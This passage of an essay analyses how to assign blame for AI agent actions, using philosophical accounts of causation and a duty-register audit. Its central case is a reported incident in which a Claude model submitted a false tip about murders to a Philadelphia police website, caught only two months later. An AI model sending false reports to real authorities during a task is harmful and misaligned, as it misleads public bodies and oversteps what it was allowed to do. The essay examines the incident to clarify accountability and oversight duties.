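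When the designers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Whoever writes the register therefore strongly influences who gets the blame. The system also never finds an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties. If the floodgate AI's only duty is to check the river gauge before opening the gate, it is not culpable under the audit even if it checks the gauge and then makes a terrible decision.

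### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

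Responsibility depends on which outcome we ask about. If the outcome is the arrival of a false tip, the model's action was a cause, and so was the decision to let the model reach live websites. The tip would not have arrived if either had been absent, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a degree of 1. Beckers's control condition is easily met if the software was running as built, but his belief condition is harder to meet. We would need to know whether the model had reason to think that the site was real and the tip was false.

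If the outcome being judged is a misdirected murder investigation, nobody caused it, because there is no sign that it happened. Marking the tip as spam was an override, since it cancelled the tip's likely effect after the model had sent it. That does not make sending the tip harmless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses the probabilities before the act, so the spam label reduces blame only to the extent that someone could have expected it. An evaluator who never considered what the police would do with a false tip can't claim credit for their filtering.

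The two-month delay is an omission, and the model played only a small part in it. Its action made a report necessary, but how long the report took depended on whether people were checking the logs. Those who deny that omissions are causes would say that nobody's inaction caused the delay. On McGrath's view, whether Anthropic's inaction caused it depends on whether the company was supposed to notice and report such actions sooner, and the police evidently thought it was. I find McGrath's view more useful because Anthropic ran the model and was far better placed than the police to discover where the tip had come from.

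Carro and Lagnado's participants could shift responsibility from a user to a developer. In this incident, Anthropic was both user and developer, because the incident came from its own evaluations and internal use. Anthropic could still divide responsibility among its teams, for instance between those who gave the model internet access and those who monitored it. A registered duty to review the model's actions on live sites within a set time, for example two days, would have made clear whose omission caused the delay.
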